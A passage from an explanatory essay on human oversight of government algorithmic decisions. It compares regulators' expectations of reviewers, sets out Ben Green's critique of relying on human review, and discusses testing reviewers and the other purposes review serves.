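Other data protection regulators want some evidence but are less specific. In its audit guide *Human review*, Britain's regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log reviewers' decisions and considerations, and suggests testing the review process on a sample. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that organisations must assess the degree of human involvement by examining the system, how it uses data and the context.

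| Framework | Status | What it expects on reviewer performance |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessment | Compulsory for covered federal systems | Answers about the process, with credit for logging overrides |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Compulsory for high-risk AI once in force | A design that makes effective oversight possible |
| Dutch draft guidance | Interpretation of binding law | Human involvement that is real |
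| UK audit guide | Regulator's expectations | Logged reviews and a test on a sample |
| Australia's 2025 guide | Good practice | Audit trail and recorded reasoning |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary self-assessment | Measured error detection and overrides |

None of the compulsory frameworks in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The framework that comes closest to measuring this share is a voluntary checklist, which the EDPS states is not a formal test of compliance. Canada's proposed 2024 amendments would have required departments to document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts and use them to fix problems, but those records would not include errors that neither the official nor the claimant noticed.

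### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, some require that officials keep discretion, and others require officials' involvement to be meaningful. All of them depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people generally can't do this reliably.

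Green's second criticism follows from the first. If reviewers don't catch the mistakes, their presence makes a flawed system look safer than it is. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official, even though they chose the system and set the official's working conditions.

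Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review the agency's justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

This would reverse the usual order for the benefits office. It would first have to explain why it needs a risk score and whether, for instance, clearer application forms would prevent the same mistakes. It would then give officials a set of old claims with known errors and compare their decisions with and without the score. If the officials made more errors with it, the office could not list their review as a safeguard and would have to change the arrangement or abandon the score.

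Green's claim about human ability is too strong as a general rule. The call screeners in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, and people identifying birds corrected most of an AI's mistakes. These exceptions show that the result depends on the task and the information available, which strengthens the case for testing. An agency can't know in advance whether its officials will act like the screeners or like the Polish job counsellors, who almost never openly corrected a profile.

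The EDPS supports the criticism that oversight lends legitimacy to bad systems. It states in its checklist that human oversight can't replace sound design, and that a system needing frequent intervention to avoid harm shouldn't be deployed until its developers fix the problem.

Canada's process includes parts of Green's proposal. Departments must state whether they considered alternatives without automation, and outside experts review systems from Level II up. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, but that isn't the same as public review. The questionnaire also has no failing score, so a department with a poor reason for automating can still answer every question and proceed at the level it is assigned.

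The main practical objection to Green's proposal is that it would take a lot of resources. A legislature or public panel couldn't properly examine every spreadsheet that helps decide a claim. Tests before launch also can't reproduce months of routine work. Agencies could reserve the full process for the systems that can do the most harm, and they could repeat the tests after launch.

#### What review does besides catching errors

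A deeper reply to Green is that human review also supports dignity, discretion and appeals. Treating people with dignity can mean letting them explain themselves to a person who can respond, even if the result doesn't change. Where the law leaves a decision to an official's discretion, no output is correct until someone has weighed the circumstances. An appeal requires a person with the power to reopen the case.

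However, the benefits official's ten-second approvals serve none of these purposes, whatever their effect on the error rate. She hasn't spoken to the claimant, considered any special circumstances or looked at the decision afresh.

An agency that relies on these reasons can collect evidence for them too. It can record whether claimants had a chance to speak to the official before a refusal, and whether officials ever depart from the usual result when the law gives them discretion. For appeals, it can check whether the person deciding is independent of the first reviewer and how often the original decision changes. The impact assessment could then state which of these purposes each reviewer serves and give the evidence.
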